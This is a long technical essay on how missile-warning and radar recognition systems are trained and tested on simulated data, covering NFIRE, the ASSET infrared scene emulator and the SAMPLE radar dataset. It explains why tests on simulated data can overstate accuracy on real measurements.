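Propellants vary widely. *Influence Of Participates On Infrared Emission From Tactical Rocket Exhausts*, an early application of SIRRM, modelled four kinds of exhaust: one with hydrogen chloride, hydrogen fluoride and carbon particles, two with aluminium oxide, and one with zirconium oxide.

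The analysts do have some measurements. The Advanced Missile Signature Center in Tennessee keeps an archive of recorded signatures, including those of threat missiles, for the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Advanced Missile Signature Center*. But each recording covers only one flight, and AEDC's *Advanced Missile Signature Center (AMSC)* lists "model extrapolation of missile signatures to other regimes and threats" among the centre's services. Extrapolation is risky because different guesses about a plume can fit the same recording. A hotter plume with less water vapour may match a cooler one with more, and the two would diverge at altitudes where nobody had recorded them.

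### NFIRE

The U.S. Defense Department's Missile Defense Agency launched the Near Field Infrared Experiment (NFIRE) satellite on 24 April 2007 to observe burning rockets at close range from a circular orbit at 425 km. Early plans also gave it an instrumented kill vehicle (the part of an interceptor that strikes the target) for a missile to narrowly miss, but the agency dropped that feature. The agency designed the satellite to last one year, hoped for two and operated it for more than eight, until August 2015, according to the agency's *Near Field InfraRed Experiment (NFIRE)* (2016).

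NFIRE's main purpose was to support missile interception, not warning. An interceptor that attacks a missile during powered flight has to hit the rocket body, which is much smaller and dimmer than the plume behind it. Interceptor designers therefore needed to know what the boundary between the two looks like from nearby. NFIRE carried three cameras to record it: one for short and middle infrared wavelengths, one for long infrared and one for visible light. By late 2012 it had carried out more than 525 experiments, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Near Field InfraRed Experiment (NFIRE)* (2012).

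NFIRE observed targets of opportunity, such as aircraft and space launches, and sources on the ground. The most ambitious observations were of rockets that the agency launched for the purpose. In 2007 and 2008, it fired a modified Minuteman II, a retired American intercontinental missile, from Vandenberg in California while NFIRE tracked it. According to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Vandenberg supports missile defense tracking test*, one such flight was meant to bring the rocket as close as possible to the satellite while the rocket's third stage was burning. At an illustrative distance of 100 km, a camera receives about 144,000 times as much light per square metre as it would at the 38,000 km from which a warning satellite might watch, even before any loss in the atmosphere.

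NFIRE also recorded backgrounds by day and night, including clouds, auroras, land, sea, and the glow of the atmosphere in different regions and seasons. Late in the mission, the agency reprogrammed it to take short-wave infrared images in very rapid succession. These showed that a satellite could detect a launch early through sunlit clouds, a problem closely related to the one behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

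The public learned much less about the plumes than about the satellite. The two fact sheets describe its second payload, a German laser terminal, in detail, including its more than 950 links and its rate of 5.6 gigabits per second, but they give no plume measurements. The agency says it used the data to "validate and update models and simulations", but neither sheet reports how far off the models had been or how much they changed.

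Engineers usually correct a model by running it with the known propellant, flight path and viewing angle of a measured flight, then comparing predicted and measured brightness at each wavelength and moment. The pattern of disagreement narrows down the cause. An error at all wavelengths suggests that the modelled temperature is wrong, while an error only at short wavelengths suggests a problem with the modelled particles, as in Bobba's comparison. Engineers then change the faulty component and test the model on flights not used for the correction. The Missile Defense Agency's *Propulsion-Related Signature Modeling* (2012) describes a similar programme, in which engineers upgrade the separate models of engine, flow and radiation as laboratory and flight data arrive.

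In Calhoon and Kenzakowski's simulations, one constant controlled how strongly the temperature fluctuated. Measurements of slow jets gave a value of 0.343, but with that value afterburning continued unchanged from 25 to 35 km, which they considered unrealistic. They chose 0.2, partly because it made afterburning die down where they expected. They disclosed this and did not claim quantitative accuracy. The result is therefore not independent evidence of when afterburning stops, because their expectation helped determine the constant.

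NFIRE's fly-bys observed the Minuteman II, an American missile whose propellant the agency knew. Its third stage burns where there is almost no air. The observations could therefore improve models of a solid-fuel plume at high altitude, but they could not test models of afterburning, which is the hardest part to predict.

### A miscalibrated detector: an invented example

This example uses invented figures, but the arithmetic applies to any detector with a threshold. A satellite measures how much brighter each pixel is than the expected background. In the simulator, readings from empty pixels vary randomly along a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a certain missile adds a signal of 7. The developer sets the alarm threshold at 5.

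The detector misses a simulated launch only if noise puts the reading at least 2 standard deviations below its average. This happens 2.3 percent of the time, so the detector finds 97.7 percent of simulated launches. An empty pixel crosses the threshold about three times in ten million, which gives about 1.2 false crossings in an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

If the real plume is 20 percent dimmer, its signal is 5.6, so the average reading is only 0.6 above the threshold and the detector finds 72.6 percent of launches. At 2.7 micrometres, a plume at 1,785 K instead of 1,920 K would be that much dimmer. This 135 K difference is smaller than the 150 K between Calhoon and Kenzakowski's two methods. If instead the simulated clouds are too smooth and the real background has a standard deviation of 1.2, the threshold is only 4.17 standard deviations above zero, and false crossings rise about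 54-fold.

| Case | Signal | Background variation | Launches detected | False crossings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test set | 7 | 1 | 97.7% | 1.2 |
| Real plume dimmer | 5.6 | 1 | 72.6% | 1.2 |
| Real background rougher | 7 | 1.2 | 95.2% | 65 |
| Both errors | 5.6 | 1.2 | 69.1% | 65 |

Warning software makes further checks before it raises an alarm, but these can magnify the error. Suppose the software requires the same pixel to cross the threshold in two successive images, the satellite takes an image every ten seconds, and noise is independent between images. The simulator then predicts about one false detection a year, whereas the rougher background would produce nearly nine a day. The true figure would probably be higher still, because real clouds persist from one image to the next.

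Training on the simulated examples determines how bright a point must be, and how much brighter than its surroundings, for a neural network to classify it as a missile. This works like a threshold, though no developer enters it directly.

### Why a simulated test set hides the error

A test set from the same simulator shares its errors, as with the Scud-B burn times. The simulator's files are identical whether the missile's true signal is 7 or 5.6 and whether the true background variation is 1 or 1.2, so any score the developer computes from them is the same.

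A larger simulated test set does not help to find a fault in the simulator. With a hundred simulated launches, the developer might measure a detection rate of 96 or 99 percent. With a million, the figure would settle very close to 97.7 percent, but it would still be the rate for simulated launches, not real ones. Keeping the test examples separate from the training examples, the standard precaution in machine learning, exposes a network that has merely memorised its training data, but not a fault that both sets share.

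Testing a detector on images from a second simulator can reveal an error only if the two simulators don't share it. If the developer trained on images from one program and tested on images from another, and both took their plumes from SPF, a plume that SPF made too bright would be too bright in both sets of images, and the test would miss the error. Varying the simulated brightness during training, say from 5 to 9 instead of fixing it at 7, makes the detector less sensitive to such an error, but someone still has to choose the range.

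Measured data can reveal both errors, and a few measurements are sometimes enough. The background error is easier to find because checking for it requires no missile. An estimate of the variation across 1,000 empty pixels from the real sensor is normally accurate to about 2 percent, so a 20 percent error would be obvious. For a sensor that has not yet flown, the nearest substitute is another satellite's measurements of clouds and the atmosphere, such as NFIRE's.

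Measuring the plume's brightness reveals the error faster than counting detections. If the true signal were 5.6, the detector would still find all five measured launches about a fifth of the time, and the developer would see no sign of the error. If the plume held steady over 25 images, averaging them would reduce the noise from 1 to 0.2, and the gap between 5.6 and 7 would be seven times the remaining noise. One well-observed launch of the missile in question would be enough. A Minuteman II flying past NFIRE does not provide this check for a foreign missile whose brightness no sensor has recorded.

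## ASSET, the Air Force simulator of infrared satellite images

A plume code gives a missile's brightness at each moment of its flight. A detector needs whole images, with the ground, clouds and sensor noise around that point of light. American missile-warning developers can produce such images with ASSET, the Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool of the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), a military graduate school near Dayton, Ohio. ASSET's main sponsor is now Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its satellites. According to the command, ASSET began in 2015 as a model for student research.

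AFIT gives ASSET only to US government agencies and their contractors. Applicants fill in a survey, and those AFIT approves get access through GitLab, a code-sharing service. Everyone else has to rely on papers and theses. The fullest description is in Young (2018), *Improving Detection of Dim Targets*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the original 2017 paper on ASSET.

### From a picture of the ground to a sensor's output

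ASSET starts from a real image, usually one from Landsat-8, an American satellite that records one sample for every 30 metres of ground. Landsat's own calibration gives the light leaving the top of the atmosphere. For other images the user can enter a range of reflectivities instead, and ASSET computes

L = τ·(ρ·E/π + ε·B(T)) + Lₚ

where L is the brightness seen from space, τ the fraction of light that gets through the air, ρ the reflectivity of the ground and E the sunlight falling on it. ε, which equals 1 − ρ, measures how well the ground radiates heat, B(T) is the brightness of a perfect radiator at the ground's temperature T, and Lₚ is the light that the air itself adds. By day, reflected sunlight dominates at a wavelength of 2 micrometres and the ground's own heat dominates at 10. The default values for the air come from MODTRAN's standard atmospheres.

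The program then blurs the image as a telescope would and adds up the light that falls on each detector. ASSET also shifts its view by a fraction of a pixel between frames, because a real satellite's pointing is never perfectly steady. Such a shift across a sharp coastline makes pixels brighten and fade much as a moving target does.

Finally, ASSET converts light into electric charge. It adds the random variation in the number of photons, the charge that builds up in the dark, and several kinds of electronic noise, then rounds each pixel to a whole number. It also inserts dead pixels, pixels stuck at a high value, and streaks. Users can save most of these layers separately, so a developer whose detector misses a target can check whether a cloud, the noise or a bad pixel hid it.

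Young calls ASSET an emulator, meaning that its images should have realistic statistics and defects even if their absolute brightness is inaccurate. For work that needs exact brightness, Young recommends slower programs such as DIRSIG, which trace rays of light through a scene.

### The user supplies the target

According to Sinn, ASSET had 182 adjustable scenario parameters and 13 target parameters by 2019. A user writes a file with only the settings to change, and the program takes the rest from a default file.

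Users can specify a target's path themselves, or set limits on its speed and acceleration and let ASSET generate a random path. They have three options for its brightness:

- They can enter the brightness at each moment.
- They can give the target's size, temperature and surface properties, from which ASSET computes reflected sunlight and heat radiation.
- They can name a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the target's signal divided by the typical random variation around it, and ASSET scales the target to fit.

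None of these options computes a plume. The second treats the target as a warm solid surface, which radiates smoothly across all wavelengths, whereas a plume's gases emit most of their infrared light in a few narrow bands. To put a realistic missile into the scene, a user has to supply a brightness curve from a plume code, and any errors in that code carry over into the images.

The third option skips the physics of the target. If a student asks for a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, every target will have that ratio, whether or not any missile would look that bright to that satellite. Most of the published studies that trained networks on ASSET images used this option, so their detection rates apply to targets of a chosen brightness and not to any particular missile.

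### Validation against cameras and satellites

Young and colleagues validated ASSET against a weather satellite and two laboratory cameras. The satellite was Japan's Himawari-8, whose pixels are half a kilometre to two kilometres wide. They gave ASSET sharper Landsat-8 images of the same places, used it to compute what Himawari-8 should have recorded, and compared the result with Himawari-8's real images.

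The manufacturer had released only some of Himawari's specifications. Young chose plausible values for the rest, then adjusted two of them (the charge a pixel can hold and the charge that builds up in the dark) until ASSET's output matched one scene in southern Australia. With those settings fixed, ASSET also closely matched a neighbouring scene. This was a fair test on new data, although the two scenes were probably similar because they were so close together.

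The match was weaker when the Landsat image came from a different wavelength band, a situation many users will face. Young then had to set the scene's darkest and brightest values, and took them from the Himawari data itself. The images still looked alike and their brightness distributions had similar shapes, but individual pixel values did not fully agree. Young presents these results as graphs and images, with no percentage error.

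A match in brightness also doesn't show that the simulated noise is correct. Suppose a user sets both the charge collected and the charge a pixel can hold to twice their true values. The two errors cancel, and the image has the right brightness. But photon noise grows only with the square root of the charge, so the simulated noise would be about 29 percent too low relative to the signal. Comparison with single Himawari images could not reveal this error, which is one reason for the laboratory tests.

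In the laboratory, the cameras, including an ordinary Canon, viewed a fixed scene from 15 metres away. The input image for ASSET came from a phone held closer to the scene. In each colour, the spread of the simulated noise was within 6 brightness levels (2.4 percent of the camera's range) of the real spread. However, Young had estimated several settings, including the strength of one type of noise, by choosing values that made the simulated images look like the real ones.

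The other camera recorded mid-wave infrared light, and Young nudged it during the recording to imitate an unsteady satellite. The target was a painted aluminium chart with holes cut in it, in front of a heated plate, so its temperatures were known. The simulated and real brightness distributions had the same general shape but didn't coincide. Given the camera's measured movements, ASSET reproduced them to within a fraction of a pixel.

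These tests support ASSET's model of the sensor better than its model of what a warning satellite sees. Young compared Himawari's images only in bands in which the ground is visible, whereas warning satellites may also watch in strong absorption bands. None of the tests included a missile or any other moving target. Young concludes that ASSET is "not intended to accurately reproduce radiometric real scenes or sensors" but to give plausible ones.

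### Better ground and better clouds

Later work at AFIT focused on ASSET's simulated backgrounds. A single broad-band image shows how bright the ground is overall but not how its reflectivity varies with wavelength, and two surfaces that look equally bright in one band can differ widely in the next. In *Modeling EO/IR systems with ASSET*, Steward, Wagner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on real satellite data to estimate the missing wavelength information, and compared the improved output with measurements from MODIS, a NASA instrument.

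Menezes, Coughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling EO/IR systems with ASSET*, extended this to reflectivity maps of the whole Earth. Their networks generate the maps from land type, elevation, texture and measured spectra, and they checked the results against real maps. The maps cover 0.48 to 2.5 micrometres, so they do not include a plume's main bands, near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres.

If ASSET uses maps from these networks, part of the background comes from a trained model instead of physical equations, and a detector trained on the images can learn that model's mistakes. Reading the source code would not reveal these mistakes, because they are in the numbers the network learned during training.

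Clouds were a second weakness. The 2017 version generated artificial clouds, and later versions made flat cloud layers from satellite pictures, most often a single NASA image of the world's clouds. This works well for sensors with large pixels. For a satellite in low orbit with much smaller pixels, users had to rescale the cloud picture to get enough detail, so two satellites watching the same place would see different clouds. A system trained to combine the two views would therefore learn from physically impossible scenes.

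*Deterministic Global 3D Fractal Cloud Model for Synthetic Scene Generation* (2024) describes a replacement cloud model intended for future versions of ASSET. It places clouds according to weather data, fills in fine detail with fractals (patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales), and stretches the result along the wind. It generates each of four cloud types in about 0.7 seconds on an inexpensive graphics card. The simulated cloud tops had brightness distributions similar to those in images from GOES-16, an American weather satellite, in one visible and two infrared bands. The developers had used GOES images to tune the clouds' shapes, so the resemblance in shape is weaker evidence than the resemblance in brightness.

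To save computing time, the model simplifies how light travels through a cloud. For a cloud that absorbs nothing, the fraction of sunlight that it sends back is

R = b·s / (1 + b·s)

where b measures how strongly each metre of cloud scatters light and s is the cloud's thickness in metres. If b·s is 1, the cloud sends back half the light, and if it is 10, about 91 percent. The model then treats the sunlit surface as matt, so that it looks equally bright from every direction. Real cloud particles scatter much more light forward than sideways, and the paper leaves that effect to future work.

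The omission matters most for thin, high clouds with the Sun low behind them, which can look far brighter to one satellite than to another. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the satellite was viewing high clouds at a shallow angle. A simulator with matt clouds would probably make such reflections too dim, even when run for the right date and hour. A network that learned from its images would then get little training in rejecting them.

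### Networks trained on ASSET images

Sinn's 2019 thesis was an early attempt to train neural networks on ASSET images, and its results depended heavily on the brightness that the user chose. The first experiments were deliberately easy, with every sequence having 16 frames of 32 by 32 pixels, the same background, and one object that never left the picture. A network trained to locate the object had a typical error of 0.31 pixels, horizontal and vertical combined, compared with 9.95 for always guessing the centre. When a second network used the first one's positions to predict where the object would go next, the typical error over the whole sequence rose to 0.45 pixels.

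The harder experiments used random backgrounds and let objects enter and leave the frame. For these, Sinn turned to U-Net, a type of network that medical researchers had developed to outline structures in scans, and trained it to mark each pixel as object or background. One version processed each image separately, and another processed 32 successive images together.

The "90% and 88% pixel prediction accuracy" reported in the thesis's summary are areas under precision-recall curves, not accuracies. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to an object, and recall is the share of object pixels that the network flags. Sinn plotted precision against recall for every possible threshold and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect network. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because a network that flagged nothing would still have classified 93 percent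 of the pixels correctly.

| Images processed together | Signal-to-noise ratio | Objects per sequence | Sequences | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Up to 10 | 500 | 0.553 |
| 32 | 20 | Up to 10 | 500 | 0.900 |
| 32, with a different loss function | 20 | Up to 10 | 500 | 0.085 |
| 32 | 10 | Up to 10 | 500 | 0.083 |
| 32 | 20 | 0 to 5 | 3,000 | 0.878 |
| 32 | 20 | 0 to 5 | 600 | 0.027 |

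The third row shows a failure of the common loss function that adds up the error on every pixel. There were 14 background pixels for each object pixel, so the network could lower its loss by labelling almost everything background. The other rows use a loss function that ignores correctly labelled background and rewards overlap between the flagged pixels and the true object pixels.

Halving the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 to 10 cut the score from 0.900 to 0.083. Sinn didn't adjust the network for the fainter targets, so a better one might have scored higher. But Sinn expects objects in real video to have ratios below 5.

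Sinn also altered the truth labels. ASSET gives each object's exact position, but labelling only one pixel per object worsened the imbalance, so Sinn labelled a block of nine. Sinn admits in the thesis that the objects were not that size. The network therefore learned to flag pixels that held little or none of the object's light. This error came from preparing the data, not from the simulator.

*Unsupervised Learning for Target Tracking and Background Subtraction in Satellite Imagery* (2021) used simplified ASSET images, without background motion, weather or sensor defects, because the goal was only a first version of a tracking method. The simplification is a sensible starting point, but it removes most of what makes detection from orbit difficult.

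The most thorough public study is *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery* (2024), by Stumpp, Byrne and George of the University of Pittsburgh and MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. The TAP Lab, Space Systems Command's laboratory for missile-warning software, sponsored MITRE's part. The team generated 700,000 images from a simulated geostationary satellite, discarded those with missing data or no target in view, and built a test set of 161,000 from the more difficult images that remained. Each image was 128 by 128 pixels and contained one target. The team computed the labels from the sensor's simulated blur instead of using the arbitrary block of nine pixels.

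Ten versions of published networks were trained, and the nine that learned the task found between 82 and 84 percent of the targets. Their false alarm rates varied much more, from 0.020 to 0.166 per image. The network with the highest detection rate found 2.4 percent more targets than one of the more cautious networks, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms.

Even the lowest false-detection rate is high for a warning system. An image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels contains 256 of these small images, so the network with that rate would produce about five false detections in each large image, or some 44,000 a day at one image every ten seconds. Later checks across successive images would have to remove nearly all of them, and this study could not test that step because its images were unrelated to one another.

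The detection rate of 82 to 84 percent also depends on the mix of targets. When the target's peak was more than 10 times the local variation in the background, the networks found almost all of them. Below 5 times, the detection rate fell quickly towards zero. No public source gives this ratio for a real missile seen by a real warning satellite.

### Results on real images

None of these studies tested its networks on measured satellite images. Sinn suggested doing so in future work, and no public study appears to have trained a network on ASSET images and then reported results on real ones. The main obstacle is access to real images. *Infrared Small Target Detection in Satellite Videos* (2024) notes that strict restrictions on infrared satellite video have left researchers short of open data, and Stumpp and colleagues say they simulated their images because no real ones were publicly available.

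Evidence from nearby fields is mixed on whether networks trained on synthetic images work on real ones. The closest comparison is the detection of satellites by ground-based telescopes, where the target is also a point of light in a noisy image. *Self-Attending Task Generative Adversarial Network for Realistic Satellite Image Creation* (2021) reports that networks trained on synthetic images of this kind "generalize poorly to real images". It proposes a second network that learns to add realistic noise to clean simulated scenes. Networks trained on synthetic infrared images of ships have done much better on real ones, but a ship fills many pixels and has a recognisable shape.

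Noise is a recurring problem in synthetic images. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes 20,000 synthetic training scenes, made partly with FLUX, an AI image generator. FLUX's images tended to be too smooth, so the researchers added distorted examples. ASSET should produce more realistic noise because it computes each source separately. The drone researchers also made their simulated drones emit more strongly against darker backgrounds to keep them visible, which probably removed some of the faint cases that are most important for training.

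### The Space Force's account of ASSET in use

The best public evidence that ASSET's images resemble real ones comes from the Space Force's Space Systems Command, which published its account in December 2025, when the ASSET team won an award from a trade association for training and simulation. Developers had used ASSET images to tune processing software for the sensor on the Wide Field of View Testbed, an experimental satellite launched into geosynchronous orbit in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Experimental IR Satellite Heads to GEO to Advance Hypersonic Missile Warning* that the satellite was meant to inform the next generation of warning satellites. According to Space Systems Command, the software needed only "minimal adjustments" once real data arrived, and the head start saved more than six months.

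This is a stronger test than any in the published studies, because nobody could have tuned the simulated images to match data that did not yet exist. If ASSET's simulation of the sensor's noise, blur or background had been badly wrong, the software would have needed a lot of rework.

It is still a single example, from a press release about an award, with no measurements. The press release doesn't define "minimal", give the detection rate before and after the adjustments, or specify whether the software included a neural network. Much of the processing of satellite data, such as correcting uneven pixels and removing the background, doesn't involve missiles. Developers would soon have noticed errors in the background, but errors in the brightness of targets could have lasted much longer. A list of the adjustments would be valuable because it would show where ASSET differed from the real sensor.

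Space Systems Command also names the programs that ASSET supports:

| Program | Purpose |
|---|---|
| FORGE | Ground software for warning satellites |
| HBTSS | Satellites that track hypersonic and ballistic missiles |
| Wide Field of View | Ground software for the experimental satellite |
| Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking, Epoch 2 | Satellites in medium Earth orbit |
| Next-Gen OPIR | Assessments of the next main warning constellation |

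Bryan Steward, chief scientist of the TAP Lab and one of ASSET's original authors, told the command that even people cleared to see classified data say they do as much as 90 percent of their development with ASSET. The figure is a maximum that users reported, not a measured average. The remaining work may include tests against real classified data, as it should, but the account has no details about it.

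### One simulator for many programs

A shared simulator has advantages. The government owns it, so programs don't each have to pay a contractor to build their own. Many users are more likely than a few to find mistakes, and every validation test benefits all of them.

The disadvantage of sharing a simulator is that several programs can make the same mistake at once. As an invented example, suppose that five programs each build their own simulator, and each simulator independently has a 10 percent chance of making clouds too smooth. The chance that all five have the fault is 1 in 100,000. If all five use one simulator with the same 10 percent chance, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of affected programs is the same in both cases, but simultaneous faults are worse because warning officers use one system to check another. If two constellations had detectors trained on the same flawed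 clouds, both might report the same false launch, and their agreement would look like confirmation to the officers.

In practice, separate simulators are not fully independent, because they can share plume codes and atmospheric data. A common tool may also be much less likely to be wrong than any of five cheaper ones. The case for sharing a simulator is strong as long as its users can check it against something independent, which is best done with measured data, though a second simulator also helps. Space Systems Command reports that its OPIR modelling centre is using ASSET to move away from obsolete government scene codes. Those codes could still serve as a rough check if someone kept them running.

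Errors are most likely to spread between programs when they are in the parts of ASSET that users seldom change. ASSET has 182 parameters and a default file, so a program that sets thirty of them uses the defaults for the other 152. The standard atmospheres, the shared cloud image and the learned maps of the ground could spread errors in the same way. Errors in target brightness are less likely to spread because each program can supply its own figures, although several programs may get them from the same plume code.

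The public record does not include a comparison of ASSET's simulated launches with real ones. The military may have made one in secret, since its satellites record real launches and AFIT lists the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which studies foreign missiles, among the sponsors of ASSET's development. The public record also does not show whether any warning model now in service was trained on ASSET images, or whether any model in service is a neural network. Space Systems Command does not name any model trained on ASSET images.

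## Simulated and measured radar returns in the SAMPLE experiment

Radar researchers have a public comparison of simulated and measured targets, which ASSET's users lack, although the targets are tanks and trucks, not missiles. In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, which pairs measured radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. Anyone can train a network on the simulated images and count its mistakes on the measured ones.

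Networks trained this way did badly at first, but within two years they reached about 95 percent accuracy, partly because SAMPLE makes the task easy. On a harder set of measured images, the best methods of 2025 and 2026 reach 87 or 88 percent.

### From a three-dimensional model to a radar image

A radar simulator starts with a three-dimensional model of the object, made of small flat facets. The user gives each facet a material, whose electrical properties determine how much of the radar wave it reflects.

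The simulator then calculates how the wave scatters. Exact programs solve the equations of electromagnetism over the whole object, which takes too long for the many thousands of images needed to train a network. Faster programs treat the wave as rays, follow each ray from surface to surface, and use an approximation called physical optics to compute what the last surface sends back. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay et al., 2025) describes one such program, Salsa, set to follow each ray through up to five bounces.

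The echoes from different parts of the object then add up:

σ = |Σ √σᵢ · e^(−j·4π·rᵢ/λ)|²

Here σ is the radar cross section of the whole object, σᵢ that of part i, rᵢ the distance of that part from the radar, λ the wavelength and j the square root of −1. The exponential represents each echo's position in its wave cycle. Two parts of 1 m² each return as much as a single object of 4 m² if their echoes are in step, and nothing if they are exactly out of step. At the 3 cm wavelength used for SAMPLE, moving one part 7.5 mm towards the radar switches from one case to the other. US early-warning radars work at about 70 cm, where the same switch requires a movement of about 17 cm, so small fittings affect their returns much less.

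The last step imitates the radar's processing. SAMPLE's images come from synthetic aperture radar, in which an aircraft sends out hundreds or thousands of pulses as it flies and a computer combines the echoes into one sharp image. Salsa can save time by calculating the scattering from a single antenna position and then adding the blur and noise of the real radar. This shortcut leaves out effects that build up as the aircraft moves, such as gradually changing shadows.

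The most important inputs are the target's shape, the viewing angle, the surroundings, and the radar's resolution and noise. The shape includes the position of movable parts, such as a turret or hatch.

### How the laboratory built SAMPLE

The measured half of SAMPLE comes mainly from MSTAR, a collection of airborne radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. For the simulated half, the laboratory started with computer models left over from the MSTAR programme, corrected their errors and rejected those that lacked detail. The makers' own account, *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, reports that they then compared each model with photographs taken during the radar flights and adjusted its doors, hatches and equipment to match. They checked positions down to about 3 cm, the radar's wavelength, and copied the original radar settings.

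The makers tried to remove every avoidable difference between the simulated and measured returns, so that any remaining differences would come from the simulation itself. They name three causes of those that remain. The simulated ground is flat, slightly rough and empty, whereas real ground has rocks, plants and changing soil. The scattering calculation is approximate. The computer models have no dents, dirt or manufacturing variations.

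The public part of SAMPLE has 1,345 pairs of images, each 128 by 128 pixels. In the usual test, a network trains on 806 simulated images taken at 14 to 16 degrees above the horizon, then identifies the vehicle in 539 measured images taken at 17 degrees.

In the laboratory's first trials, a network trained on measured images almost always classified other measured images correctly. The same type of network trained only on simulated images did far worse. In a plot of how a network trained on measured images grouped all the images, the simulated and measured images of most vehicles lay side by side but did not overlap.

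### Why 95 percent was too good

In *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment challenge problem*, Scarnati and Lewis (2019) processed the images before training, for example by smoothing out the grainy speckle in radar images. This helped when no measured images were available for training. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) combined several known methods for improving networks' performance on unfamiliar data, and reached almost 95 percent accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images without training on any of them.

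Later critics found several reasons to distrust that figure. SAMPLE shows the vehicles from only a 70-degree range of directions, leaving out the head-on and side-on views that may be the hardest. The simulated vehicles match the ones the radar recorded, down to the open hatches, which would not be possible for an enemy's tank. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes a less obvious problem, that SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image to centre the vehicle exactly as in its simulated partner, which requires a pair of images of the same target from the same angle. Under slightly less favourable conditions, the accuracy fell from almost 95 percent to 66.

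SAMPLE remains a common test of whether a network can handle the change from simulated to measured data. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) introduced its successor, which adds vehicles absent from the training data and different versions of those in it.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

A French group at the company Scalian, working with the defence ministry, chose a harder test. Its networks had to recognise ten types of vehicle in 3,203 measured MSTAR images that covered every direction and included variants of two of the types. For training, the group downloaded one 3D model of each type from the internet and gave it generic materials. The group did not try to match the individual vehicles that the radar had recorded.

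In a 2025 study, Camus and colleagues compared Salsa with MOCEM, an older simulator that the company develops for the ministry. MOCEM searches a model for shapes known to reflect strongly, such as plates and corners, and applies a formula to each. They gave both simulators the same vehicle models and materials, and used the same method to train the networks on both sets of images.

| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
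|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Salsa | 86.4% |
| Both | 87.9% |

The gap of almost six points came from the simulators alone, although both use the same approximate physics and their images are hard to tell from measured ones by eye. Combining the two helped a little, presumably because some of their errors differ. The group reports similar results, without giving figures, from a repeat on another radar and other targets. In that repeat, the people who made the simulated images and trained the networks never saw the test data.

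Much of the progress came from the training method. For each image, the program randomly changes the resolution, the background, the radar noise and the vehicle's position, so that the network cannot rely on any one setting. It also alters the images to make them harder, using

x′ = x + ε·sign(∂loss/∂x)

where x is the brightness of a pixel, x′ its new brightness and ε a small fixed step. Each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss. A network that still gives the right answer after such changes depends less on fine details that the simulator may have got wrong.

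In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) measured how much the simulated ground affects recognition. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so they simulated the same 21,600 images over different ground surfaces and trained networks on each set. Without these bounces, the networks recognised 77.9 percent of the measured images. Perfectly flat ground gave 79.4 percent, and nine kinds of rough ground gave between 82.3 and 86.4 percent. Accuracy also depended on how finely the simulator sampled the vehicle. It was 85 percent with one ray per square centimetre, but fell to 42 percent with one per tenth of a square metre.

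The group could tell which ground was best only by using the measured images, so it also trained on all nine kinds of rough ground at once. A single network then averaged 86.5 percent accuracy, as good as training on the best individual surface, and five networks voting together reached 87 percent.

The 2026 study also shows that a simulated test set can overstate a network's accuracy. The group tested the networks trained on all nine surfaces on new simulated images, which it had deliberately made more difficult in order to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. The networks scored 93.6 percent on these images and 87 percent on the measured ones, so their error rate on real data was about twice what the simulated test indicated.

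The remaining errors vary by vehicle. In the 2025 study, the networks mistook 20 percent of T-72 tanks for T-62s, a similar Soviet tank. Counting the two as one class raised accuracy from 87.9 to 92.1 percent. A decoy designed to look like a warhead poses the same difficulty.

### What a few measured images add

Another way to close the gap is to mix some measured images into the training data. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) tested this on the extended version of SAMPLE in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. They trained networks on simulated images plus 0 to 250 measured ones, and tested them on the remaining measured images. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the ten vehicle types they had to name.

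| Measured images in training | One network | 25 networks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 35.2% |
| 250 | 86.2% | 92.2% |

The 250 images, about 19 for each of the 13 vehicle types used in training, doubled the accuracy of a single network. Each batch of images added less accuracy than the one before.

Averaging improved the networks' results when their training data included measured images, but worsened them otherwise. All 25 networks learned from the same simulated images and differed only in their random starting values. Averaging can cancel errors caused by those starting values, but not errors in the shared images.

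Flynn and colleagues' 43 percent is not directly comparable with the French group's 87 percent, because the two experiments used different simulated images, test sets and training methods. Flynn and colleagues randomised the images less heavily, which probably left more for measured data to correct. Camus and colleagues concluded that measured data are more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the finished network than for training. This advice suits missile warning, where a developer may have only a handful of recordings and would have none left for testing after training on all of them.

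The networks in Flynn and colleagues' experiment had measured examples of every vehicle they had to identify. A developer of missile-warning software would rarely have measured examples of foreign missiles. SAMPLE's makers included a similar case among their challenge problems, in which only some of the vehicles have measured images. One technique trains a second network to make simulated images look measured. Camus and colleagues report that the French group's earlier work found this second network could not improve images of vehicles it had not seen. If the same holds for missiles, recordings of a Minuteman would do little to correct simulated returns from a foreign missile.

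### Studies of missiles and warheads

Open studies of missile recognition often report very high accuracy, and most test on simulated returns. In *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data*, Byl, Demers and Rietman (2010) identified objects from simulated radar cross sections at two wavelengths, and their best method was right at least 95 percent of the time.

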